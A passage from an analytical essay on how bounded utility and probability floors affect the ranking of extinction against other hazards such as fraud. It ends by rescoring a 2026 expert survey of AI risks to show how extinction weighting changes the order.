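Suppose one anti-fraud scheme would certainly save a million life-equivalents, while another would save 1.1 million, but only if humanity is about to die out. In the worked example, the second scheme is better, although it has an 80% chance of achieving nothing. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case in which historians in a utopia can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that their past was secretly terrible. Bounded utility can favour an action that helps a few people only if the theory is true over one that helps everyone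 if it is false, even though the theory is almost certainly false. People often adopt a limit on value to avoid favouring long shots, but the limit leads them to favour different ones.

A limit can also make the value of an action depend on people nobody can affect, as in Wilkinson's example of ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas argue that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty can't plausibly be trivial just because a lot of great things happened in remote galaxies long ago. The exponential curve above partly avoids this objection, because another $10^{11}$ lives in a distant galaxy would shrink the losses from fraud and extinction by the same factor, leaving their order unchanged. Other curves don't have this property.

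Kosonen shows that if value depends on the sum of everyone's wellbeing, bounded theories sometimes favour options that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose a disaster threatens two groups of a trillion people each. Plan A has a 50% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Plan B has a 45% chance of saving only the first group, a 45% chance of saving only the second, and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Plan A gives every person a better chance of survival, but with $K$ at $10^{12}$ it scores 0.43 and Plan B scores 0.57. Some people will accept this result because they think losing everyone at once is especially bad, but that belief also gives them a reason to rank extinction higher.

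The value of $K$ is also hard to justify. Moving it from $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$ changes every break-even probability in the table by a factor of 100, and no measurement can settle which is right. The utopia thought experiment doesn't help much, since it compares two excellent futures without showing how many present lives either is worth. A very high limit achieves little. Kosonen notes that someone with a high enough limit would still pay Pascal's mugger. Suppose the money in the wallet could save one life. A victim whose $K$ is $10^{12}$ should then hand it over for a large enough promise, provided the chance that the mugger is honest exceeds about 1 in a trillion.

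Maxipok is also hard to defend by assuming that value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi point out that, for this defense to work, the limit would have to be low enough that most surviving futures come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already.

### Does badness have a limit too?

The curve above has an upper limit but no lower limit, so good and bad lives count differently. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this creates a dilemma for defenders of a limit.

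MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. A decision-maker can let this happen or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the hell ten times as large. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. (MacAskill and Assadi attach the 10% to the painless ending, apparently by mistake.) If badness had a limit and the original hell had already reached 99% of it, the gamble would be worthwhile even with a 98% chance of the larger hell. Most people would find that appalling. Beckstead and Thomas likewise doubt that extra years of a bad life become less bad as they accumulate.

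Suppose only goodness has a limit. Humanity could in principle reach about $10^{22}$ star systems. If a happy civilisation around one star is close to the best possible future, while suffering keeps adding up across systems, the worst future is more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as the best future is good. Survival then has negative expected value if the chance of that worst future is above 1 in $10^{22}$. Extinction would no longer count as a loss, and promoting it might even be one of the best things anyone could do. MacAskill and Assadi point out that maxipok does not recommend this, so a limit on goodness alone is a poor way to defend it.

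The argument relies on a tiny probability of a vast harm, which is the kind of reasoning a limit was supposed to prevent. But someone who limits only the value of good outcomes can't reject it on those grounds, because a tiny probability of enough suffering can still outweigh everything else in their ranking. They could also set a lower limit far below zero, but they would then have to justify that number too.

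### A large background

A limit makes less difference if the world already contains an enormous amount of value that nobody can affect. Any smooth curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. MacAskill and Assadi point out that a bounded theory may therefore rank actions almost as if value had no limit, if everything humanity could ever do is small compared with the rest of the world.

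This doesn't work for the exponential curve, which bends just as sharply wherever the world is on it. It does work for a curve that flattens more slowly, such as

$$U = \frac{T}{T+K}$$

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, estimate how many animals have lived on Earth. They assume at least $10^{11}$ wild mammals at any time, a tenth of which die each year, which gives $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ since the dinosaurs died out. Counting a typical mammal as a fiftieth of a human leaves about $10^{16}$, and weighting mammals by lifespan and number of brain cells leaves about $10^{13}$. The table applies the slower curve to these backgrounds, with $K$ at $10^{12}$, $10^{16}$ future lives and a 20% chance of an early end:

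| Background | Equivalent human lives | Break-even probability against F |
|---|---|---|
| Past humans | $10^{11}$ | 1 in 5.5 million |
| Past mammals, weighted by lifespan and brain cells | $10^{13}$ | 1 in 55 million |
| Past mammals, each a fiftieth of a human | $10^{16}$ | 1 in 12.5 billion |
| Past vertebrates, unweighted | $5 \times 10^{20}$ | 1 in 10 billion |

With no limit, the answer was 1 in 10 billion, so by the third row the limit no longer helps fraud's place in the ranking. The background could be even larger. The universe is at least 100 times the size of the part humanity could ever reach, so if life is common, nearly all of it is beyond human influence.

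The table assumes that animals' lives are good. Many wild animals die soon after birth, and Tarsney and Thomas think their average wellbeing is probably close to zero and may be negative. Any number of lives with zero wellbeing would add nothing to $T$.

Background animals with neutral lives would still matter to average utilitarianism, which values a world by its average wellbeing and so also limits what extra people can add. Tarsney and Thomas consider ten billion present people, a 50% risk of extinction and $10^{17}$ future people who would be twice as well off. Without the animals, it would be worth giving up 1% of present wellbeing to lower the risk by 1 in 200. With $10^{13}$ animals, lowering it by 1 in 400,000 would be enough. With $10^{20}$, the figure would be 1 in 2 billion, the same as if value adds up.

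A defender of limits could refuse to count anyone whom present actions can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that people should try to make the whole world better, not just their own future. They also show that this restriction can make people with the same values work against each other. Suppose Ann can create a person with wellbeing 0 who will soon die, or one with wellbeing −1 who will still be alive when Ben makes his choice. Ben can then create three people at 5 or one at 6, and both Ann and Ben want the highest average wellbeing among the people they can affect. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and creates one person at 6, for an overall average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, he creates three people at 5 to dilute the bad life, and the average is 3.5. So Ann deliberately creates the worse life, although the average would have been 3.75 if she had created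 the person at 0 and Ben had created three people at 5.

### An uncertain background

Past animals' lives may have been neutral on average, but nobody knows. Because of that uncertainty, Tarsney's rule applies, and a long shot stochastically dominates a certain gain if its probability exceeds the gain divided by the range of uncertainty. Anyone who always prefers more value to less should choose the dominant option, even if their utility has a limit.

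The rule requires a background in which extremely good and extremely bad totals are not too improbable. The exponential curve has no floor, so with such a background the worst totals can give every option an expected utility of minus infinity, and the options then can't be ranked. They can be ranked using a curve with both a ceiling and a floor, and that ranking has to follow the rule.

Tarsney thinks the average vertebrate counts for at least a ten-thousandth of a human. At that rate, the vertebrates in the table count for $5 \times 10^{16}$ human lives, and nobody knows whether those lives were good or bad overall. A range of uncertainty of $10^{14}$ life-equivalents therefore seems cautious. Preventing extinction then dominates preventing fraud if the chance that extinction would destroy a vast future exceeds

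$$\frac{10^{6}}{10^{14}} = 10^{-8}$$

or 1 in 100 million. If only 1% of surviving futures are vast, extinction needs a probability above 1 in a million. LeCun's upper limit is a hundred times higher than that, while the public's 1 in 15 million is too low.

The result is closer for a donor with $3,500, which Tarsney takes as the cost of saving one life through public health. With a range of $10^{14}$, the donation needs at least a 1 in $10^{14}$ chance of securing a vast future. Its chance is too low, at 1.4 in $10^{15}$, on Tarsney's cautious figures for work against engineered diseases and a 1% chance that survival leads to such a future. If $100 billion could lower the total risk of extinction by one percentage point, as Benjamin Todd estimated, the chance would be 3.5 in $10^{12}$, which is more than enough. Even 1% confidence in Todd's estimate would bring the donation above the threshold,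 so Tarsney thinks reducing existential risk would probably be the better choice.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018), an earlier paper on stochastic dominance, acknowledges that the rule may require some gambles that look like Pascal's mugging, with a chance of success of one in a billion or less, but argues that this shouldn't count against the rule. The rule doesn't imply full fanaticism, because raising the prize from $10^{52}$ lives to infinity hardly changes the probability needed for dominance. Below that probability, someone with bounded utility can still put fraud first, however large the future is.

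## How improbable must extinction be before a ranking may ignore it?

A limit on value still lets every probability count, whereas a probability floor sets any probability below a threshold to zero. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* reports that Nicolaus Bernoulli, the mathematician who devised the St. Petersburg game, suggested a floor in 1714 to deal with the game's infinite expected winnings. He also saw that someone would have to specify the threshold.

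### Where to put the floor

The French naturalist Buffon set the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000. Hey and colleagues explain in a commentary on his essay that his mortality tables gave a 56-year-old man about that chance of dying on any given day, and that men of that age do not fear dying that day. The mathematician Condorcet set the threshold at 1 in 144,768. He calculated this as the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within 24 hours, and thought the difference would worry nobody.

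The historian Edward Gibbon replied to Buffon in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* that people ignore the danger of dying today because they don't think about it. He asked whether anyone would feel perfectly at ease if their name were on one of the 10,000 tickets in a public lottery to choose someone for immediate death. He was right that Buffon had described how people feel without showing that the feeling is reasonable.

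The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), defends a much lower floor of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. That is roughly the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row, which Monton treats as impossible. With this floor, only the first 50 possible results of the St. Petersburg game count. Each adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the game is worth $50, which Monton is willing to pay. He doesn't think everyone must use the same floor, though he considers a floor of 1 in 2 irrational. He wants a floor because people live only once, and someone who always maximises expected utility may make a choice that will very probably ruin their life.

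*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* uses repeated bets to support a floor below which probabilities may be ignored. Suppose a bet has a 1 in $10^{21}$ chance of paying off. Someone who took one such bet every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion bets and almost certainly never win. This test is sensible for a person's own gambles, but one lifetime is too short a period for judging the risk of extinction, which threatens every generation and has to happen only once.

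In the running example, suppose extinction (hazard X) has a probability of one in a million and would remove $10^{16}$ lives. Fraud (F) is certain to cause a loss of a million life-equivalents, and the cyberattack (C) has an expected loss of 500,000.

| Floor | Expected loss from X (life-equivalents) | Order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 billion | X, F, C |
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 0 | F, C, X |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 0 | F, C, X |
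| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 10 billion | X, F, C |

Buffon's floor moves extinction from first place to last, and the change is abrupt. Extinction would count as a million times worse than fraud if its probability were just above 1 in 10,000, but would count for nothing if the probability were just below that.

Monton's floor cannot change the order when $10^{16}$ lives are at stake. At the floor of 1 in 2 quadrillion, the expected loss from extinction is only five lives, so fraud already ranks far ahead. The floor can change the order only if the future would hold more than about $2 \times 10^{21}$ lives, and a future that large requires space settlement or simulated minds.

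Most published forecasts are well above all these thresholds. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's threshold. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% is below it, and the public's 1 in 15 million is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's.

### What exactly to ignore

Kosonen distinguishes several ways of applying a floor, which can give different results. In her example, with deaths in place of dollars, the floor is 3%. Flood A has a 50% chance of killing 10 people and a 1% chance of killing 100. Flood B has a 49% chance of killing 10 and a 2% chance of killing 100. Otherwise nobody dies. Flood B is clearly worse, because it is just as likely to kill people and more likely to kill 100.

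**Naive discounting** drops every outcome whose probability is below the floor and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. For Flood A, this removes the chance of 100 deaths and leaves a 50 in 99 chance of 10 deaths, or 5.05 expected deaths. Flood B comes to exactly 5, so it looks better than Flood A even though it is worse.

**Stochastic discounting** uses the probability of losing *at least* a given number of lives. Flood A has a 51% chance of killing at least 10 people, which gives 5.1 expected deaths. The chance of killing at least 100 is below the floor, so the analyst counts 100 deaths as if they were 10.

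**Tail discounting** orders the outcomes from worst to best, cuts 3% of the probability from each end, and scales up the rest. For Flood A, this leaves a 48 in 94 chance of 10 deaths, which is also about 5.1 expected deaths.

| | Expected deaths, no floor | Naive | Stochastic | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood A | 6.0 | 5.05 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Flood B | 6.9 | 5.00 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Stochastic and tail discounting rank the floods as equally bad. Kosonen then breaks the tie by comparing their ordinary expected values, which correctly ranks Flood B as worse.

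Naive discounting can also leave no outcomes to evaluate. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each result has a tiny probability, so a player who ignores them all sees no reason to play. Pruss would instead replace the highest payoffs with a lower figure and the lowest with a higher one.

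Barrington (2022) points out another problem in *Deontological decision theory*, which is that people who ignore tiny probabilities can't tell a small risk from a much smaller one. In *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay for Rethink Priorities, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck gives the example of a free choice between two missile launchers to use against an asteroid. One has a 1 in 1 billion chance of success and the other 1 in 2 billion. Anyone should take the better launcher, but a person who treats both chances as zero has no reason to. A tie-breaking rule solves this, but if tiny probabilities matter enough to break ties, it is hard to explain why people should otherwise ignore them.

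Even stochastic and tail discounting can make people pay for something they could have kept for free. Kosonen's example works like this, with a floor of 2%:

1. A person holds a ticket with a 98% chance of winning $1 and a 2% chance of leading to a coin toss. The toss either wins $1 or loses $1 million.
2. Overall, the chance of losing the million is 1%, so the person ignores it and sees a 99% chance of winning $1.
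3. If the toss comes up, they will have the option to cancel it. They know they would do so, because a 50% chance of losing $1 million is far above the floor.
4. Cancelling would reduce their chance of winning $1 to 98%. They therefore pay a small fee now for a ticket that doesn't let them cancel.

They could have had the same gamble without the fee by keeping the first ticket and never cancelling. The result is the same however large the possible loss is, even if it is the whole human future. Kosonen thinks this makes floors much less plausible as a theory of rational choice. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for deciding which small probabilities to keep leads either to fanatical verdicts or to cyclic preferences.

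### A century or a day

A floor also makes the ranking depend on how the analyst describes a hazard. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over a century, spread evenly over time:

| Hazard as listed | Probability | Buffon's floor | Condorcet's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction this century | 1 in 100 | Counts | Counts |
| Extinction in a given year | 1 in 10,000 | Just counts | Counts |
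| Extinction in a given month | 1 in 120,000 | Ignored | Counts |
| Extinction on a given day | 1 in 3.65 million | Ignored | Ignored |

An analyst who lists each day separately can therefore remove the entire 1% risk from the ranking without changing any forecast. Doing the same under Monton's floor is much harder, because the analyst would have to divide the century into periods of about a ten-thousandth of a second.

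Buffon's own example has the same weakness. A man with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day has a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which is high enough to justify making a will. Similarly, Rethink Priorities points out that the chance of a car accident on the way to the shops is the sum of the chances for every inch of the road. A driver who considered each inch separately would find every risk negligible and never wear a seatbelt.

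Kosonen shows that treating equally good outcomes as the same doesn't solve the problem, because extinction on Tuesday is very slightly better than extinction on Monday, so every day still counts as a separate outcome. The analyst could instead add up the probabilities of all the slices before applying the floor, but would then have to decide where to stop adding. Extinction from any cause over all time is practically certain, so it would pass any floor. The sensible choice is probably the total risk over the period that present decisions can affect, but the floor itself doesn't justify that choice.

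Tail discounting avoids the problem, because cutting an outcome into smaller pieces doesn't change its place in the order from worst to best.

### Would a floor defeat the case for preventing extinction?

Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that even people who ignore tiny probabilities should give the far future great weight. She answers three arguments against this view.

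Kosonen rejects the objection that extinction is too unlikely to count, because the main estimates of its probability exceed any reasonable threshold for ignoring an outcome. She adds that tail discounting, which ignores only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, would keep extinction in the calculation even if it were very unlikely. Extinction lies between those ends if better and worse futures both have more than a negligible probability.

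This second reply doesn't help much with a ranking of hazards. Each loss in the ranking is the difference between what happens with the hazard and what would have happened without it, and Kosonen describes a version of tail discounting that applies to these differences. Under that version, extinction is the largest loss on the list, so at a probability of one in a million it falls in the tail that Buffon's floor would cut off.

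**The likely future is too small.** Someone with a floor might ignore space settlement and digital minds as too improbable, which would greatly reduce the number of future lives. Kosonen tests this with a donor who has $10,000. At about $4,000 per life, malaria nets would save 2.5 lives. For AI safety, she uses Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a 0.1% risk of which $1 billion would remove 1%. The donation then lowers the risk by

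$$0.001 \times 0.01 \times \frac{10{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-10}$$

or 1 in 10 billion. To do more good than the nets, it needs more than 25 billion future lives to be at stake. The table assumes a constant population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years:

| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in risk | Future lives needed to match 2.5 lives saved | How long humanity must last on average |
|---|---|---|---|
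| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33 quadrillion | 83 quadrillion | 600 million years |

The AI figure doesn't depend on space travel, and hardly any of it depends on humanity lasting for an improbably long time. If humanity has an average of 265 years left, the next 2,000 years account for all but about one of them. Even if the risk stayed at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would last about 550 years on average.

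The weak point in Kosonen's reply is the assumption about how much risk $1 billion can remove. On Jones's baseline assumptions, it would remove about a thousandth as much as Greaves and MacAskill suppose. AI safety would then need 25 trillion future lives, or about 180,000 years at the same population. That is longer than Kosonen's cautious estimate of 87,000 years, which counts only natural causes of extinction. Her reply therefore works if safety spending is as effective as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, but not if Jones is closer to the truth.

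Assuming a smaller future changes the ranking of hazards less than it changes the choice of charity. If 12 trillion people would live over 87,000 years, extinction outranks fraud at any probability above 1 in 12 million. That threshold is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's floors, so the ranking still depends more on the choice of floor than on the size of the future.

**One person makes no difference.** In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this the strongest of the three arguments. The donor's $10,000 matters only if a catastrophe would happen without it but not with it. If the probability of that is 1 in 10 billion, a donor with Buffon's or Condorcet's floor ignores it and buys malaria nets. A donor with Monton's floor doesn't ignore it, since 1 in 10 billion is about 200,000 times that floor.

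This argument doesn't change where extinction ranks among hazards by size, but it could still persuade everyone who reads the ranking to work on something else.

### A billion missiles

Rethink Priorities uses a case from the philosopher Richard Chappell in which an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth. A billion people could each do something moderately burdensome, such as firing a missile, that has an independent 1 in a billion chance of saving the world. If everyone fires, the chance that at least one missile hits is about 63%. But if everyone treats probabilities below 1 in 100 million as zero, no one fires and everyone dies, even though they all followed the rule correctly.

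Kosonen uses a similar case to create a dilemma for people who think one person's donation is too small to matter. If they say that each person should consider what the whole group can achieve, then the donor should consider everyone who works on AI safety or pays for it, and together they may well make a difference. If they refuse to consider the group, their rule lets the asteroid hit. Kosonen concludes that their argument fails either way.

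Her figures only partly support this conclusion. She estimates that spending $1 billion would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's floor but only a tenth of Buffon's. She calls this estimate, which assumes a 0.1% risk, conservative. If the risk were 5%, the same spending would lower it by 1 in 2,000, which is above both floors.

A commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, rejects the idea that a group's chances matter. The commenter argues that someone who judges actions by their effects on wellbeing should compare the results of the choices they have. A donor can't choose what everyone else does, so the commenter sees no reason for the donor to care what would happen if everyone gave. The commenter doesn't defend the floor, and allows that it may be wrong for other reasons.

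Kosonen suggests several justifications for counting the group. People may have reasons to act together and do their share. They may have a duty to follow whatever rule would have the best results if everyone accepted it. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, and one person's donation counts as evidence that similar people will donate. The commenter finds the last idea plausible but doubts that it makes enough difference unless the universe contains a vast number of similar people.

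It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Kosonen asks whether it includes future generations or distant aliens who face asteroids of their own. The larger the group, the less often anyone may ignore a small probability. The members' chances also have to be fairly independent. If a million people face the same mugger, either he has magical powers or he doesn't, so a million payments are barely more likely than one to get anyone the reward.

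The same question arises when one person makes many small choices. Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith think people should judge similar choices together, and Pruss would apply the floor to whole policies. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people consider a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. If that is right, people have less reason for a floor as they group more choices together.

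Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, similarly argues that it is hard to find a view that rules out work for the far future without also ruling out seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt is reasonable but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of something enormous. The distinction is fair, since wearing a seatbelt is almost no sacrifice and protects the driver on thousands of journeys. But it gives a government much less excuse for ignoring extinction, because a government can also spread its effort over many years and projects.

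### Known chances and guesses

Buffon and Condorcet took their floors from mortality tables, which record how often people of a given age die. Rethink Priorities argues that a floor is easier to defend when no such record exists. At a well-run casino, a gambler knows that a roulette wheel has an 18 in 38 chance of landing on red. At an unfamiliar casino, the gambler might think the wheel is equally likely to be fair or to always land on black. Their probability for red is then half of 18 in 38, or about 24%. This probability is a credence, a degree of belief that partly reflects ignorance of how the wheel works.

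Estimates of extinction from AI are credences too, since forecasters have no past cases or agreed theory to work from. Rethink Priorities also puts the chance of averting an "AI apocalypse" in this group, but notes that the probability needn't be small.

People often lack the evidence to distinguish a very small probability from zero. For example, someone who thinks a new technology has a one in a billion chance of killing everyone may have no evidence against one in 10 billion, or against zero. Monton calls such probabilities amorphous, and thinks people shouldn't make life-changing decisions that they would reverse after slightly adjusting a guess.

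In a related defence, Smith argues that every practical rule allows some error, as when a builder accepts a board that is 2 mm too wide, so people may ignore sufficiently small probabilities but don't have to. Rethink Priorities worries that this assumes what Smith needs to prove, since critics say that ignoring small probabilities leads to worse decisions. The limits of the evidence are a better reason to ignore them, and basing the floor on how precise the evidence is also makes it less arbitrary. The floor is still somewhat arbitrary, because people have to decide how much uncertainty is too much.

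Rethink Priorities doesn't conclude that people should always round down. Suppose someone knows only that a missile's chance of stopping the asteroid is between zero and 1 in 900 million. Wasting a missile is much less serious than losing the Earth, so the person has good reason to act on the higher figure. Rounding down makes more sense when many unlikely possibilities point in different directions. Hiller and Hasan similarly argue that the victim in Pascal's mugging may discount the mugger's offer if keeping the money could bring many equally unlikely rewards that nobody has mentioned.

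For AI extinction, this defence could justify a much higher floor than Buffon's, because the evidence is so imprecise. But someone who treats 0.38% as zero because they can't tell the two apart probably can't tell 0.38% from 1% either. The asteroid example suggests using the higher figure when underestimating a risk would do far more harm than overestimating it, so imprecise evidence is a poor reason to put extinction last in a ranking of hazards.

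A tiny probability of success is a better reason to doubt that a particular project will help than to leave extinction out of a ranking. Rethink Priorities warns that work meant to prevent an AI catastrophe might bring one closer. If a $10,000 donation had a 2 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction and a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing it, the difference would be 1 in 10 billion, the same as Kosonen's estimate. But no available evidence could show that the donation was more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it.

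## How do published expert rankings score extinction?

In the June 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues, human extinction gets the same severity score as a disaster that kills slightly more than a million people. The top severity category in the UK's national risk register also has no upper limit, and the register leaves out the most extreme version of each danger. Rankings like these are poor evidence that experts care less about extinction than about cyberattacks or false information, because nobody asked the experts how much worse extinction would be.

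### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to the harm they expected by September 2030. They did this twice, once assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk and once assuming no such efforts.

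Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people with relevant expertise runs from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Averaging their answers gives each of the 24 risks a mean severity between 1 and 5. These are the top five if organisations carry on as they are:

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
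| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The severity scores are almost equal and all the ranges overlap, so the survey gives only weak grounds for ranking any of these five above the others.

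The table omits the risk closest to loss of control, AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. Experts gave it about a 17% probability of catastrophe, higher than for false information, yet false information has the higher mean severity. The mean counts harm in the middle of the scale as well as at the top, and false information will probably do some harm whatever happens. One expert pointed out that a single superintelligent system might turn out either safe or catastrophic, with little in between. Someone who expects that will put many points at the bottom of the scale, which lowers the mean however bad the top is.

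Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to choose, from the whole list, the three risks that most concerned them over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer agree on basic facts, tied at 21.6%. Competitive dynamics and false information, both in the top five for severity, weren't among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but 20th by severity.

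Some of this mismatch may come from who answered, since experts chose their concerns from all 24 risks but rated severity only in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't measure, and some written comments support this. One expert set aside probable harms that companies and governments were likely to fix, such as data leaks, and chose overreliance partly because it would be so hard to reverse. Another chose loss of human agency because the chance to prevent the worst outcomes might disappear within five years.

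Permanence appears in only a few places on the scale, such as "authoritarian lock-in". The survey also excludes any extinction after 2030, whereas the forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament run to 2100.

### One step up the scale

The severity scale covers ten areas of harm, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists as ranging from physical harm to democratic norms and privacy. Two of them have numbers that are easy to compare:

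| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

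The smallest financial loss in level 5 is a thousand times the smallest in level 4, but the score is only one point higher. Suppose one risk is certain to cause severe harm (level 4), while another is equally likely to cause substantial harm (level 3) or catastrophic harm (level 5). Both have a mean severity of 4. If we take the smallest loss in each level, the first risk costs $100 million and the second costs about $50 billion on average, which is 500 times as much.

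The top level, level 5, covers an even wider range. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people as the million at which the level begins, and ten billion times as many lives would be lost if we count Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future ones. One expert complained that the survey would call it a catastrophe if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's pay, even in a future where AI had turned out well. Another described an AI system creating a virus that escapes from a laboratory and kills humanity. Both outcomes belong in level 5. A third expert thought a category above catastrophic might be needed.

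An extra category wouldn't help much if the ranking still used an average. If extinction has a probability of 0.02% and moves from level 5 to a new level 6, the mean severity rises by 0.0002, which would disappear in rounding. To give extinction its due weight, an analyst would have to multiply each probability by the size of the harm instead of by its level number.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the same level on the scale may not mean the same amount of harm in every area, and that the harm from authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. For someone who counts future generations, even 100 million could be far too low.

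The thresholds for money and deaths don't match well either. Shulman and Thornley used a cautious figure of $7 million per life, which makes $100 billion, the threshold for a financial catastrophe, worth about 14,000 lives. The smallest financial catastrophe is therefore about a seventieth as bad as the smallest catastrophe measured in deaths. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some listed risks do more damage than that every year. This left a gap, and one expert asked where to put losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

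Experts may also have thought mainly about whichever area was easiest to measure. One wrote that AI scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would pass the catastrophic threshold within five years. If others reasoned this way, some of the survey's probabilities refer to large but familiar economic losses rather than mass death. The published averages can't show how many did.

The probabilities are also open to doubt. Saeri and colleagues note that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

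The limit at the top of the scale matters little when a government is deciding whether to act on a risk. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a chance that high as intolerable. Even if the true figure is half as large, the chance of catastrophe gives a government good reason to act, leaving extinction aside. The limit becomes a problem when the government has to decide which risk to tackle first.

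### Two of the risks rescored

The survey gives the probability of a catastrophe but not its size, so turning the results into expected deaths requires extra assumptions. The simplest is that every catastrophe kills exactly 1 million people and that smaller harms count for nothing. Dangerous capabilities then cause

$$0.215 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 215{,}000$$

expected deaths, and false information causes

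$$0.128 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 128{,}000$$

Now suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the catastrophes from dangerous capabilities would be human extinction, and that false information would never lead to it. These shares are invented, since the survey has no question about them. On present lives alone, the expected deaths from dangerous capabilities rise to

$$0.215 \times (0.999 \times 10^{6} + 0.001 \times 8 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.9 \text{ million}$$

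The risk is now nine times as bad, though its score in the survey hasn't changed.

The assumption implies a 0.0215% chance of extinction by 2030. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 800 million people by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. Extinction must be less likely than such a catastrophe, so 0.0215% is too high if the lowest of those figures is right. Hubinger's estimate is far higher, at over a 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

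The next table adds fraud (F), which is certain to cause a loss of 1 million life-equivalents over the same period. D stands for dangerous capabilities and I for false information. Every row after the first keeps the assumption that 1 in 1,000 catastrophes from D causes extinction.

| Assumption | Expected loss from D | Expected loss from I | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every catastrophe kills 1 million people | 215,000 | 128,000 | F, D, I |
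| Extinction possible, present lives only | 1.9 million | 128,000 | D, F, I |
| $10^{16}$ future lives | 2.15 trillion | 128,000 | D, F, I |
| $10^{16}$ future lives, with each loss limited to $10^{10}$ | 2.4 million | 128,000 | D, F, I |
| $10^{16}$ future lives, ignoring five-year probabilities below 1 in 10,000 | 2.15 trillion | 128,000 | D, F, I |
| $10^{16}$ future lives, ignoring yearly probabilities below 1 in 10,000 | 215,000 | 128,000 | F, D, I |

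D moves ahead of fraud once we allow that some of its catastrophes could be extinction. Counting future generations makes its lead enormous but doesn't change the order. On present lives alone, D overtakes fraud when more than about 1 in 2,200 of its catastrophes is extinction. Including $10^{16}$ future lives lowers that threshold to 1 in 2.7 billion.

Limiting each loss to $10^{10}$ lives, the lower of the two limits tried earlier, removes nearly all of that lead, but D still ranks first. Fraud would rank first again only if the limit were below about 3.7 billion lives, which would count the death of everyone alive as less than half the actual loss.

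The last two rows use Buffon's floor of 1 in 10,000. Extinction's probability is above that floor over five years but below it in a single year, at about 1 in 23,000. With Condorcet's floor of 1 in 144,768, extinction would count in both rows.

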